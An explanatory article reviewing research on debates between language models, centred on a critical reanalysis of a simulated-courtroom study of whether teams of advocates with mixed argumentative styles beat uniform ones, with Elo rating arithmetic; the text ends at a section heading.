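# Team composition in debates between language models: when mixed teams outperform uniform ones

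## What does it mean for a team of language models to win a debate?

In a debate between language models, two or more AI systems of the kind that power chatbots read and reply to one another's arguments, usually for a fixed number of rounds. Some researchers set up such debates to get more reliable answers from the models. Others want to know how well a human or machine judge can decide between two opposing claims when capable systems argue for each. When a whole team argues one side, the experimenter can choose members who differ in a stated respect, such as their style of argument (a mixed team), or members who are alike in that respect (a uniform team). Whether the mixed team does better depends heavily on the measure of success, and published studies use quite different measures.

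Each participant in a debate is an agent. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent broadly as something that can plan, remember and use tools, but a debating agent is often just a language model, called its backend, and a prompt. The prompt is the text that tells the model what role to play, which side to take and sometimes how to speak. On each turn, a program sends the backend the prompt and the arguments so far, and the text it returns is the agent's speech. Two agents can therefore use the same model and differ by a single word in their prompts. *Strategic Persuasion with Trait-Conditioned Multi-Agent Systems for Iterative Legal Argumentation* (Siedler, 2026) builds the advocates in a simulated courtroom this way, with prompts that make one advocate "charismatic" and another "quantitative". The judge is the model or person that considers both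 sides and decides who wins. A model acting as judge has its own prompt.

### A verdict or a correct answer

In adversarial debate, each side defends an assigned position and wins if the judge decides in its favour. The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training two agents on a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. The method was meant to help people supervise tasks too complicated for them to check directly, since an opponent with a reason to expose false claims might do part of the checking. In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture, and debate between two agents raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

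In such a game, it is worth measuring both how often a debater wins and how often the judge is right. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had two models argue for opposing answers to a question about a science-fiction story, which the models could read but the judge could not. With the most persuasive debaters, model judges picked the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% with no debate, and human judges did so 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. But when a single adviser argued for one answer with no opponent, the judge became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive.

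A debate does not always help the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for their view before and after they read a debate on a little-known scientific or technological development. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, although that fall could be chance (p = 0.068). So a team that wins more verdicts is better at persuading that judge, but researchers need separate evidence to show that the debates made anyone's judgments more accurate.

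In cooperative debate, the models are all on the same side, and they succeed if their final answer is correct, whichever model gave it first. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of one model answer a question independently, read each other's answers and then revise their own. In one example, two copies count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy gets the algebra wrong and answers 225. The other correctly works out that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After reading this, the first copy accepts the 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. After one more exchange, it also answers 595.

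For the question of mixed teams, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) belongs with the cooperative studies, even though its debates have an affirmative side, a negative side and a judge. The objective in the debaters' prompt is to find the correct answer, and the score is the share of puzzles solved. In one puzzle, the debaters must work out how many times a small circle turns as it rolls around a circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, though three is tempting.

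### Multi-agent debate since 2023

Early results for cooperative debate were encouraging. With three agents and two rounds, Du and colleagues raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% to 81.8% and on grade-school mathematics from 77.0% to 85.0%. Within months, *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provided a first comparison of mixed and uniform teams. It used small panels of agents to grade chatbot answers, gave each agent a different persona (a character or manner that the prompt tells the model to adopt), and checked the grades against human ones. A single ChatGPT agent was right on 53.8% of the questions and the mixed panel on 60.0%; with GPT-4 the figures were 61.3% and 63.8%. When every agent received the same role description, the panel did worse than the mixed one and showed no real gain over a single agent. The benchmark has only 80 questions, so the mixed panel's improvement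 over a single agent amounts to five questions for ChatGPT and two for GPT-4, but people still cite the study as evidence that personas must differ.

Later work tested whether the discussion itself produced the gains. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that voting, which requires no discussion, accounts for most of the gains that earlier papers had credited to debate. Averaged over seven benchmarks, one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 72.1%. Five copies that debated for two rounds scored 73.8%, and five copies that voted on their first answers without discussion scored 76.9%. Choi and colleagues explain that if each agent updates its belief by counting the answers of the agents it can see, its expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from one round to the next, even though individual agents move toward or away from that answer. *The Cost of Consensus*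 (2026) adds a second control, in which agents revise their own answers over several rounds without seeing any others. On a set of hard exam questions, this matched or beat debate for all three models tested.

These findings do not apply directly to adversarial teams. Three models arguing for the same answer have no need to vote, because they already agree on what they want the judge to decide. Neither the early successes nor the disappointing results show whether a mixed team persuades better than a uniform one.

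The best guide to current practice is the 2026 survey by Motger and colleagues, who reviewed 141 studies: 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, when the search ended in July. Some studies try several set-ups, so the survey codes 151 configurations. The agents have differing personas in 53.6% of them and share one in 44.4%. Mixing models is much less common than mixing personas. Each debate runs on a single model in 81.5% of configurations and on several in 27.8%, with studies that try both counted twice. A judge appears in 38.4% of configurations.

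The 53.6% have not produced much evidence about mixed teams, because most studies build persona diversity into the system without varying it. Motger and colleagues note that researchers rarely treat it as an independent variable, which makes it hard to tell which forms of diversity help. For example, if agents with four different personas beat a single agent, the improvement could come from the number of agents or from their variety.

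The 53.6% figure covers personas of every sort, including opposing positions and fields of expertise, so little can be concluded from it about style in particular. Only 46.4% of configurations define personas explicitly, whether by hand or automatically, which suggests that about 11 of the 81 "mixed" configurations have no explicit persona. The survey also included only studies in which agents discuss a shared task collaboratively, so its figures mainly describe cooperative debate.

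### Four ways in which members can differ

Style is how an agent argues, for example warmly, aggressively or with numbers. Motger and colleagues call this personality and separate it from background, which is what the agent supposedly knows. They think the effects of personality are harder to isolate than those of an assigned position. Style is the easiest thing to vary, because a new adjective in the prompt is enough. Siedler's traits are adjectives of this kind, so each one is a very short persona.

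Models from different developers differ more deeply than personas do, because they have learned from different data and make different mistakes. Two recent studies, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) and *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), examine both sources of diversity. However, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking* reports that a model acting as judge tends to favor the side that runs on the same model, so a team with mixed backends could gain or lose verdicts for that reason alone.

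Members can also differ in assigned stance, the position each must defend. A cooperative panel can use different stances to force disagreement, for instance by having one agent attack whatever another proposes. In an adversarial debate, teammates rarely differ in stance, because the whole team defends one position and the opposing team defends the other.

Finally, the members may divide the work. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, built a debating team of four agents. A searcher collects material, an analyzer plans the case, a writer drafts the speech and a reviewer sends it back until it is good enough. Over 200 debates on 66 Chinese motions, some of them against experienced human debaters, the best version performed at about the human level. This mixed team wins, but its success is not evidence for mixing styles, because the audience hears a single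 speech and much of the benefit could come from research and revision that a lone agent never did.

What follows is mainly about style. A clean test of style changes only the manner of arguing and keeps the backend, the stance and the division of tasks fixed. Even then, the members of a uniform team differ somewhat, because a language model's output is partly random. Du and colleagues found that copies of one model gave a diverse range of answers to the same question. The test therefore compares teams that have some variety with teams that have more.

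### Beating the average and beating the best

The first of three common measures is the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given side. Some positions are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have each debater argue both sides of every question and average the results. An average of 50% means that the two debaters are equally persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) points out that the judge's prior beliefs can affect how open it is to persuasion, so even a carefully measured win rate depends on the judge as well as the debater.

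An Elo rating, which comes from chess, turns many such results into one number per competitor. A win raises the number and a loss lowers it, by more when the result was unexpected. The gap between two ratings gives the expected win rate of A against B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 70 points thus corresponds to winning about 60% of the time, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%.

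The reversal rate instead measures stability, as the share of repeated runs of the same case that end in a different verdict. A low rate does not mean the verdicts are good, since a judge who convicts everybody has a reversal rate of zero.

Suppose that three uniform teams, each with three members of a single style, win 60%, 50% and 40% of their debates against the same opponents and before the same judge. Using teams of three rather than single agents keeps team size the same when we compare them with a mixed team. A team with one member of each style then wins 55%. It outperforms the average uniform team, which wins 50%, but not the best one, so anyone who knew these win rates would send three members with the strongest style.

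The 55% win rate does not even show that the styles help each other. A judge might give two-thirds of its attention to the strongest speaker and a sixth to each of the others, so that the team's chance of winning is a weighted average of the three win rates. That average is 40 + 8.3 + 6.7, or 55%, without any interaction between the speakers. Because a weighted average of 60, 50 and 40 cannot exceed 60, only a win rate reliably above 60% shows complementarity, a gain from combining styles beyond what the best of them achieves alone.

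Beating the average still has some practical value. Someone who doesn't know which style works best and picks one at random can expect to win 50% of the time, so a mixture that wins 55% is a sensible hedge. The hedge is no longer useful once someone has tested each style separately.

Organisational psychologists make almost the same distinction for human groups. A group shows weak synergy if it exceeds its members' average individual performance, and strong synergy if it matches or exceeds its best member. (Complementarity is slightly stricter, since a tie does not count.) Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, applied the stronger standard to teams of four language models that discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. They express the shortfall as a fraction of the best member's score, which for the example above would be (60 − 55)/60, or 8.3%.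 On a range of difficult benchmarks, the teams fell short by between 6.3% and 41.1%, and telling the team which member was the expert did not eliminate the shortfall. The standard is demanding because the "expert" on these benchmarks is whichever model does best on the particular question.

Judging from the transcripts, one reason is that the members tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and they did worse the more they compromised. These were cooperative tasks with correct answers. A team of advocates starts with a fixed conclusion and doesn't need to compromise on the verdict, so its shortfall could well be smaller or absent.

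## How was the courtroom experiment on mixed teams set up?

In Siedler's simulated courtroom, a prosecution and a defence argue over a short case file before a model acting as judge. He gave the advocates different styles and ran thousands of trials to learn which styles win and whether a mixture of them wins more often.

Siedler works at Aleph Alpha Research in Heidelberg. The study is a workshop paper from AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems. The workshop's page *Best Paper Award and Lightning Talks* lists it among the short talks.

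Most other simulated courts are designed to resemble real ones. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agents System* (2026) introduces SimCourt, which follows Chinese court procedure, and tests whether its trials help a system predict the prison term, probation and fine in each case. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) simulates a five-stage civil trial with a judge, a plaintiff and a defendant, and scores the quality of the final judgment. In AgentCourt, which the survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) counts among the early works, lawyer agents argue against each other and build up knowledge as they go. Siedler instead used simpler cases, which he calls abstract task environments. He gave up legal realism so that the rules of a particular jurisdiction, or gaps in real records, would not interfere with the comparison between styles.

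### Ten invented cases

A language model wrote the ten cases, and Siedler checked them by hand for consistency and plausibility. Each case has a name, a one- or two-sentence summary, a list of evidence and a list of legal issues.

| Case | Dispute | Legal issues |
|---|---|---|
| State v. John Doe | Assault at work; Doe claims self-defence | Self-defence, assault |
| Greenfield Corp. v. Alex Cruz | Software not delivered; Cruz blames incomplete requirements | Breach of contract, contractual obligations |
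| State v. Rita Holmes | Shoplifting; Holmes claims an accident | Theft, intent to steal |
| Smith v. Rodriguez | False rumours; Rodriguez claims they were opinion | Defamation, freedom of speech, reputation damages |
| Anderson v. Larson Realty | Eviction; the landlord alleges lease violations | Tenant rights, lease compliance, unlawful eviction |
| People v. Terry Nguyen | Drunk driving; Nguyen disputes how police ran the sobriety test | Driving under the influence, test procedure, improper administration of evidence |
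| Jones v. BrightView Hospital | Nerve damage after surgery; the hospital cites a consent form | Malpractice, informed consent, standard of care |
| City v. Ben Foster | Repeated noise complaints; Foster disputes the volume | Noise ordinance violation, community disturbance |
| Emily Park v. Phoenix Corp. | Missed promotion; the company cites a better candidate | Gender discrimination, employment law |
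| Taylor v. Rustic Restaurants | Fall on a wet floor; the restaurant claims it had a warning sign | Personal injury, negligence, adequate warnings |

Only four of the ten cases are prosecutions by a public authority. The other six are civil disputes, but the judge still chooses between "guilty" and "not guilty", so a guilty verdict against the restaurant presumably means Taylor wins.

Every case lists three items of evidence, but each item is only a label, with no document attached. The noise case, for instance, includes Foster's own decibel recordings but no decibel reading. Advocates therefore have to argue without knowing what the evidence shows, or make it up. In the one trial that Siedler prints, the prosecution tells the court that John Doe followed his co-worker and threw the first punch. Neither detail is in the appendix's version of the case file. The files also contain almost no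 quantities, so an advocate with the trait "quantitative" has few figures to use.

### Nine traits and a short prompt

Siedler sorts the nine traits into four archetypes, whose names and descriptions draw on Aristotle's writing about persuasion and virtue. He uses Aristotle as an organising metaphor and does not claim to reconstruct Aristotle's psychology.

| Archetype | Trait | Intended behaviour |
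|---|---|---|
| Rhetorician | Charismatic | Appeals to emotion and rapport, beyond the bare facts |
| Rhetorician | Folksy | Speaks as a peer, to win trust |
| Rhetorician | Moralistic | Frames the case in terms of the good and of ultimate justice |
| Technician | Pedantic | Holds to the letter of the law, often at the expense of its spirit |
| Technician | Quantitative | Relies on logical demonstration and hard data |
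| Gladiator | Tenacious | Persists with a difficult argument under pressure |
| Gladiator | Provocative | Stirs up anger or conflict for tactical advantage |
| Diplomat | Transparent | Presents the case exactly as it is |
| Diplomat | Methodical | Leads the listener through a complex chain of cause and effect |

The prompt is much shorter than this table. It opens "You are a [traits] [role] Agent in a court case", and the program fills in the brackets with words such as "folksy" and "defense". It then asks the agent to contribute arguments based on the case and to adopt a tone that reflects its personality, and it ends with "Be super concise." The template has no place for the intended behaviours. Elsewhere in the paper, Siedler mentions instructions that encode each archetype's tendencies, but he also writes that agents' prompts differ only in the role and the list of traits. If so, a model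 given the trait "pedantic" has to interpret the word without further guidance.

Teams typically have three members. The number of ways to choose three different traits from nine is

$$\binom{9}{3} = 84,$$

and these are the 84 team configurations in the paper's headline figures. If it also matters which member speaks first, second and third, there are 9 × 8 × 7 = 504. The count of 84 leaves out any team whose members all share one trait, such as three charismatic advocates. It contains just one team from a single archetype, since only the Rhetoricians have three traits. Of the other 83 teams, 39 draw on two archetypes and 44 on three.

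### From opening statements to verdict

A trial starts with an opening statement from each side. The teams then argue for a fixed number of rounds, going through the legal issues one at a time in each round. On each issue, the prosecution argues first, with the defence's previous argument in its prompt, and the defence then replies. After the last round, each team summarises its arguments, and the judge reads the two summaries and gives a verdict.

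The assault case has two legal issues, so a three-round trial has six exchanges, or twelve speeches. Two openings, two summaries and the verdict bring the total to 17 pieces of text. A case with three issues has 23.

In Siedler's single mode, one agent speaks for each side throughout. In team mode, the members take turns in a fixed order. If a team of three makes six arguments, each advocate speaks twice. A two-round trial of the assault case has four arguments per side, so one advocate speaks twice and the other two speak once, unless the opening statements also count as turns.

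The protocol has no step in which teammates confer, plan together or comment on a draft. This differs greatly from the cooperative teams of Pappu and colleagues, whose members discussed each problem. A courtroom advocate can still build on a teammate's speech if the advocate can see it. The caption to Siedler's overview diagram mentions shared memory, but the step-by-step protocol specifies only that each agent receives the opponent's preceding argument.

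Siedler also models the trial as a game. The state is the case file plus everything the two sides have argued so far. A move is any text an agent might produce, and the payoff comes only at the end, when one side wins and the other loses. A trait makes some texts more likely than others, so choosing traits sets a broad strategy and leaves the wording to the model.

The judge runs on the same template as the advocates, with the role "judge" and the traits "fair" and "ethical". Siedler intends these traits to make the model weigh the evidence impartially and ignore rhetorical style. The model writes both a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1 as part of its answer. Because the judge works from summaries, a charismatic phrase can sway it only if the phrase appears in the summary.

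The printed trial, the assault case, shows how the traits affect the prose. Charismatic, folksy and moralistic prosecutors (the only possible team drawn from a single archetype) face charismatic, folksy and pedantic defenders. The prosecution opens by describing the workplace as somewhere "we earn our bread, share a coffee". The defence calls Doe "a hard-working fella" who found himself backed into a corner. Both openings are plainly folksy, but it is harder to find anything pedantic in the defence's. The judge finds Doe not guilty, with a confidence of 0.65.

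### Which models ran the trials

All the agents in a run, including the judge, use the same model, either DeepSeek-R1 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Siedler wanted to compare traits, and a judge from a different developer would have introduced differences between models.

Every agent has a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.9 and a maximum of 512 tokens. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely next word. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability. A token is a word or part of one, so 512 tokens is several paragraphs.

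These settings may not describe the DeepSeek trials. That backend is listed in the results tables as "deepseek-reasoner", the name of a model in DeepSeek's online service. According to DeepSeek's guide to the model, temperature and top-p have no effect on it, and the token limit covers both its answer and the reasoning it writes beforehand. If a limit of 512 tokens was in effect, an advocate could have used them all on reasoning before it began its speech.

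The exact DeepSeek model used in these cases is also uncertain. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the name "deepseek-reasoner" referred to R1 from January 2025 until 21 August 2025, when the company switched it to a newer model, V3.1, and by December it referred to V3.2. Siedler gives no dates for his trials, so if he used the online service, some or all of the "R1" results could come from a later model.

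Nobody can now repeat the experiment exactly through these services. DeepSeek planned to retire the name "deepseek-reasoner" on 24 July 2026. Since 1 December 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the copy of its release notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Anyone with enough hardware can still run R1, because DeepSeek published its weights.

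### How a verdict changes the ratings

Siedler scores the trials with Elo ratings, and he gives the ratings to traits. No team has a rating of its own. Every trait starts at 1500, and a side's strength in a given trial is the mean rating of its traits. The usual Elo formula turns the gap between the two means into an expected score $E$ for each side. The actual score $S$ is 1 for the side that wins and 0 for the side that loses. If the judge is undecided, both sides score 0.5. Each trait's rating $R$ then changes according to

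$$R \leftarrow R + K'(S - E), \qquad K' = 32\,(0.5 + c),$$

where $c$ is the judge's confidence. The step size $K'$ runs from 16, for a judge with no confidence at all, to 48 for a judge who is certain. Between evenly rated sides, a certain verdict moves each rating by 24 points and a verdict with zero confidence moves it by 8.

Suppose the printed trial is the first one. All the ratings are 1500, so each side has an expected score of 0.5. The confidence of 0.65 makes the step size 32 × 1.15 = 36.8, and each update is half of that, 18.4 points. The defence won, so its traits (charismatic, folksy and pedantic) each gain 18.4 points, and the other side's traits (charismatic, folksy and moralistic) each lose the same amount. Charismatic and folksy appear on both sides, so their gains and losses cancel.

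| Trait | Change for the defence | Change for the prosecution | New overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charismatic | +18.4 | −18.4 | 1500 |
| Folksy | +18.4 | −18.4 | 1500 |
| Pedantic | +18.4 | (absent) | 1518.4 |
| Moralistic | (absent) | −18.4 | 1481.6 |

Suppose the same two teams meet again with the same result. The defence's mean rating is now 1506.1 and the prosecution's is 1493.9, so the defence has an expected score of about 0.518. A second acquittal at 0.65 is therefore slightly less surprising than the first, and it moves the ratings by 17.8 points instead of 18.4. Pedantic rises to about 1536 and moralistic falls to about 1464.

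The rule gives every trait on a side the same credit, no matter who made the argument that persuaded the judge. In this example, the pedantic trait gains credit even if the folksy defender did all the persuading. Such misplaced credit should tend to average out over many trials with changing teammates. Siedler describes a rating as the marginal performance of a trait across many teams.

Siedler keeps three sets of ratings. In the overall pool, used in the table above, a trait's rating can change whichever side has it. The prosecution pool counts only trials in which prosecutors have the trait, and the defence pool only those in which defenders have it. After the printed trial, charismatic would be rated 1518.4 in the defence pool and 1481.6 in the prosecution pool, although its overall rating is unchanged. He computes all three pools separately for each experimental condition and writes that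 he does not compare ratings across backends.

### The seven conditions

The appendix reports trials under seven conditions:

| Agent mode | Traits | Rounds | Backend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Single | 1 | 2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Single | 1 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Single | 2 | 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Team | 1 | 2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Team | 1 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Team | 2 | 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

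Siedler does not define the trait count, but it appears to be the number of traits in each agent's prompt. If so, a single agent with two traits might have to be both charismatic and quantitative. A team of three agents with one trait each would have three traits in total, as in the printed trial, while a team with two traits per agent would have up to six.

Gemini appears only with two traits and three rounds, and DeepSeek only with one trait. There is no one-round condition for teams.

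Siedler reports more than 7,000 trials in total but does not break them down by case or condition. The figure may come from having each of the 84 teams prosecute once against every team, including itself, which would make 7,056 trials, but he does not describe such a schedule.

The paper also proposes experiments that match none of these conditions. In one, which Siedler calls the "Diversity Dividend", he would compare a team of three "logical" agents with a team of one aggressive, one logical and one empathetic agent, and measure the win rate and the judge's confidence. Another would give the same evidence to three judges: a strict legalist, a compassionate reformer and an "unbiased machine". A third would vary the number of rounds from one to ten and track the quality of the arguments and how often they repeat.

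### Hypotheses and headline claims

Siedler began with three hypotheses. He expected mixed teams to outperform uniform ones, because different traits would cover different dimensions of persuasion. He expected emotionally grounded traits, especially charismatic, to help consistently. And he expected a system trained to choose traits to find strategies beyond his list of nine. He also asked, without stating a hypothesis, how the number of rounds affects the stability and quality of the verdicts.

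His main evidence for the first hypothesis is the average Elo rating in different groups of conditions, and he concludes that mixed teams with complementary traits "consistently outperform" uniform ones. He adds that the strongest configurations combine archetypes, such as a Rhetorician with a Diplomat or a Technician with a Gladiator, and that uniform teams' results vary more from case to case.

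Siedler reports that the quantitative and charismatic traits contribute most to winning. Transparent and methodical come next, especially alongside one of those two, while provocative helps in some match-ups but hurts a team that overuses it. He bases these claims on the trait ratings and on how often each trait appears in the leading configurations. He also asked DeepSeek's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 to rank the traits within each possible group of three, with two points for the most important, one for the second and none for the last. The models could rank the traits without any information from a trial, so the rankings measure their assumptions about persuasion.

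He also claims that verdicts become more stable as debates lengthen from one round to three, and that the defence does better with traits chosen by his trained system, the Trait Orchestrator, than with the best fixed combinations.

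## Do the courtroom results show that mixed teams win?

The courtroom results do not show that mixed teams win, because no published figure compares a mixed team with a uniform one under the same conditions. Siedler's main evidence is a table of average Elo ratings, which groups the seven conditions by agent mode, backend, trait count and number of rounds. It has no row for mixed or uniform teams. The paper only proposes the experiment that would compare them directly, the "Diversity Dividend".

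The ratings contain some information about style, especially the quantitative trait. To see how much, we need to know what goes into the averages.

### Trait count and backend change together

Siedler reports in particular that "two-trait teams consistently outperform single-trait configurations" on both sides. These are the averages behind that claim, leaving out the rows for the number of rounds:

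| Conditions | Average prosecution rating | Average defence rating |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | 1693.3 | 1558.0 |
| Two traits | 1786.1 | 1885.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1693.3 | 1558.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1786.1 | 1885.3 |
| Single advocate | 1713.4 | 1617.5 |
| Team | 1728.3 | 1696.8 |

The rows for one trait and for DeepSeek are identical, as are the rows for two traits and for Gemini, because every one-trait condition ran on DeepSeek and every two-trait condition ran on Gemini. The two-trait conditions are 93 points ahead for the prosecution and 327 points ahead for the defence. Because of this confounding, the lead could come from the second trait, the change of model, or both, and no reanalysis of these averages can tell which. Siedler's own rule against comparing ratings across backends also excludes the comparison.

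The change of model could easily matter, since the same personality prompt can affect different models very differently. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) told every member of a team to be very unkind, uncooperative and selfish, among other things. On open-ended research tasks, this reduced the milestones completed by GPT-4o teams from 10.5 to 3.5, while Claude Sonnet 4 teams completed 10.8, about the same as their usual 10.5. Siedler also reports that Gemini responded more than DeepSeek to rhetorically rich traits.

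Keluskar and colleagues mostly studied teams whose members all had the same personality, but they also ran a small pilot in which one disagreeable agent joined an otherwise cooperative team. The pilot tested whether a dissenter stops a team from agreeing too early, so its result would be weak evidence about persuading a judge. Its design is still suitable for studying team composition, because it changes the mix of personalities while keeping the model the same.

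### An average of winners

The averages also leave out most of the traits. For each condition, Siedler publishes the rating of the best prosecution trait and the best defence trait:

| Condition | Best prosecution trait | Best defence trait |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, single, 1 round | Quantitative, 1706.0 | Quantitative, 1547.3 |
| DeepSeek, single, 2 rounds | Charismatic, 1665.2 | Quantitative, 1544.9 |
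| DeepSeek, single, 3 rounds | Transparent, 1693.0 | Quantitative, 1530.6 |
| DeepSeek, team, 2 rounds | Quantitative, 1710.5 | Tenacious, 1567.1 |
| DeepSeek, team, 3 rounds | Quantitative, 1691.8 | Quantitative, 1599.8 |
| Gemini, single, 3 rounds | Charismatic, 1789.4 | Quantitative, 1847.3 |
| Gemini, team, 3 rounds | Charismatic, 1782.7 | Quantitative, 1923.4 |

The paper does not explain how the averages were formed, but a little arithmetic settles it. The mean of the five DeepSeek prosecution ratings is

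$$\frac{1706.0 + 1665.2 + 1693.0 + 1710.5 + 1691.8}{5} = 1693.3,$$

which is exactly the published average for DeepSeek. The same calculation reproduces every other average in the table to within a tenth of a point. So an "average prosecution rating" is the average of the winning traits' ratings, and the other eight traits in each condition contribute nothing to it.

Averaging all nine traits would not have helped. When both sides have the same number of traits, the winning side's traits gain as many points as the losing side's lose, so the mean of the overall ratings stays at 1500 in every condition, however well the advocates argue. In the separate prosecution and defence pools, one mean can rise only if the other falls by the same amount, assuming that both pools use the same expected score for each trial, as the formula suggests.

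This changes the meaning of Gemini's higher ratings. Its best traits are rated higher than DeepSeek's on both sides, but the two sides cannot both have become better at beating each other. Instead, the best trait is further ahead of the rest with Gemini. Averaged across the two sides, it is 336 points above the mean of its pool, compared with 126 points with DeepSeek. Perhaps Gemini's verdicts depend more on style. The ratings do not show that an advocate with two traits would beat an advocate with one, because the conditions are separate tournaments and those advocates never met.

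Part of the best trait's lead is also luck. A rating moves after every verdict, even if the trait's real persuasive power never changes. For evenly matched sides with one trait each, the standard deviation of this random movement is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{200\,K'}{\ln 10}},$$

or 57 points for the step size of 36.8 in the printed trial. Running more trials does not reduce it, because each new verdict partly overwrites the old ones. After about 13 more trials, an earlier verdict has lost half its influence. If nine traits were equally persuasive, the highest rating would still be about 84 points above the mean on average. Siedler gives no such estimates, and these assume that he published the final rating from a single run through the trials.

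Picking the best of nine traits is a smaller version of a selection problem that other kinds of ranking also have. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) chose the top model using half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks, then scored it on the other half. The first score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by people's votes, on a scale much like Elo's. In a simulation for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a developer who privately tested 20 versions of a model and published only the best one gained about 50 points.

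The order of the matches also affects the ratings. *When Elo Lies* (2026), a study of ratings for competitive programming, found that the same model could receive drastically different ratings depending on the order of its submissions, the contests chosen and the randomness of its answers. It recommends several runs under fixed settings. The courtroom tables give a single rating for each winning trait, with no margin of error, so a gap of 20 or 30 points between two conditions is little evidence of a real difference.

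### Where are the uniform teams?

The 84 team configurations include no team whose members all share a single trait and only one whose members all come from a single archetype, so it is hard to see which uniform teams the mixed ones could have "consistently" outperformed.

The seven conditions do not settle the question, because none of them has a trait count of three and the count is ambiguous. If the count means traits per agent, which fits the statement that each agent has a distinct trait, then the experiment had no uniform teams.

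The count could instead be for the whole team. Siedler's phrase "two-trait teams" suggests this, as does his later comparison of fixed two-trait and three-trait configurations with a trained system that supplies one trait for each of three agents. The members of a DeepSeek team would then all share a trait, and the Gemini teams would be the mixed ones, so the uniform and mixed teams would run on different backends. Under either reading, there is no comparison of mixed and uniform teams on the same backend.

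Siedler claims that the strongest teams combine archetypes, but 83 of the 84 possible teams do so. If the teams were ranked at random, there would be an 88% chance that all of the top ten combined archetypes.

His two examples of successful pairings are only a little more informative. Of the 84 possible teams, 33 contain a Rhetorician and a Diplomat, and another 24 contain a Technician and a Gladiator, so 68% of teams have at least one of these pairings. To show that the pairings help, he would need to report how much more often they occur among the best teams than among the rest, and he does not.

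### Teams and single advocates on the same backend

One comparison does avoid the change of model. Three pairs of conditions have the same backend, trait count and number of rounds, and differ in whether one advocate or a team speaks for each side. Siedler does not print the differences, but subtracting his ratings for single advocates from those for teams gives:

| Matched conditions | Prosecution | Defence |
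|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, one trait, 2 rounds | +45.3 | +22.2 |
| DeepSeek, one trait, 3 rounds | −1.2 | +69.2 |
| Gemini, two traits, 3 rounds | −6.7 | +76.1 |

The best defence trait is rated higher in teams in all three comparisons, by a mean of 55.8 points. For the prosecution, the mean difference is 12.5 points, and two of the differences are practically zero. Siedler's averages put the team advantage for the defence at 79.3 points, partly because Gemini accounts for one of the three team conditions but only one of the four single ones, so its high ratings count for more in the team average.

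This is the most favourable evidence for mixed teams in the tables, but it could be due to chance. All three differences for the defence are positive, which would happen one time in eight if mixing had no effect, and each difference is about as large as the random variation in a single rating. The pattern may still be real, perhaps because a defence benefits from changing speakers when it has to answer several different charges.

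The rating method alone could also produce the pattern, because a side's strength is the mean of its traits' ratings. Suppose a quantitative speaker makes a side 30 points stronger. A quantitative advocate who argues alone will be rated about 30 points above the others. In a team of three different traits, the quantitative one must be rated about 90 points above its teammates to raise the mean by 30.

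The DeepSeek ratings after three rounds fit this almost perfectly. The best single defender is rated 1530.6. The best defence trait in teams is rated 1599.8, which would give its side a mean of 1533.3 if its two teammates were rated 1500. The two ratings are 69 points apart but could describe the same advantage over an ordinary opponent. The match may be a coincidence, since the tables don't include the teammates' actual ratings. The effect would disappear if a trait's influence shrank to a third when it made only a third of the speeches. Ratings also move more at random when a side has more traits, because each rating then has less effect on the mean and its errors take longer to correct.

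Even a real advantage for teams would not show that mixing styles helps. Judging by the condition labels, teams argued only against teams, and single advocates only against single advocates. Moving from one advocate to three added speakers, and it added styles only if the members had different traits, so any advantage could come from the extra speakers alone.

In the Gemini conditions, the best prosecution trait was rated slightly higher when a single advocate had two traits (1789.4) than in teams (1782.7). Since a single advocate with two traits already combines two styles, this is a small hint that dividing the speeches among several agents added nothing for the prosecution.

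### A rating of 1923 and a win rate of 37.5%

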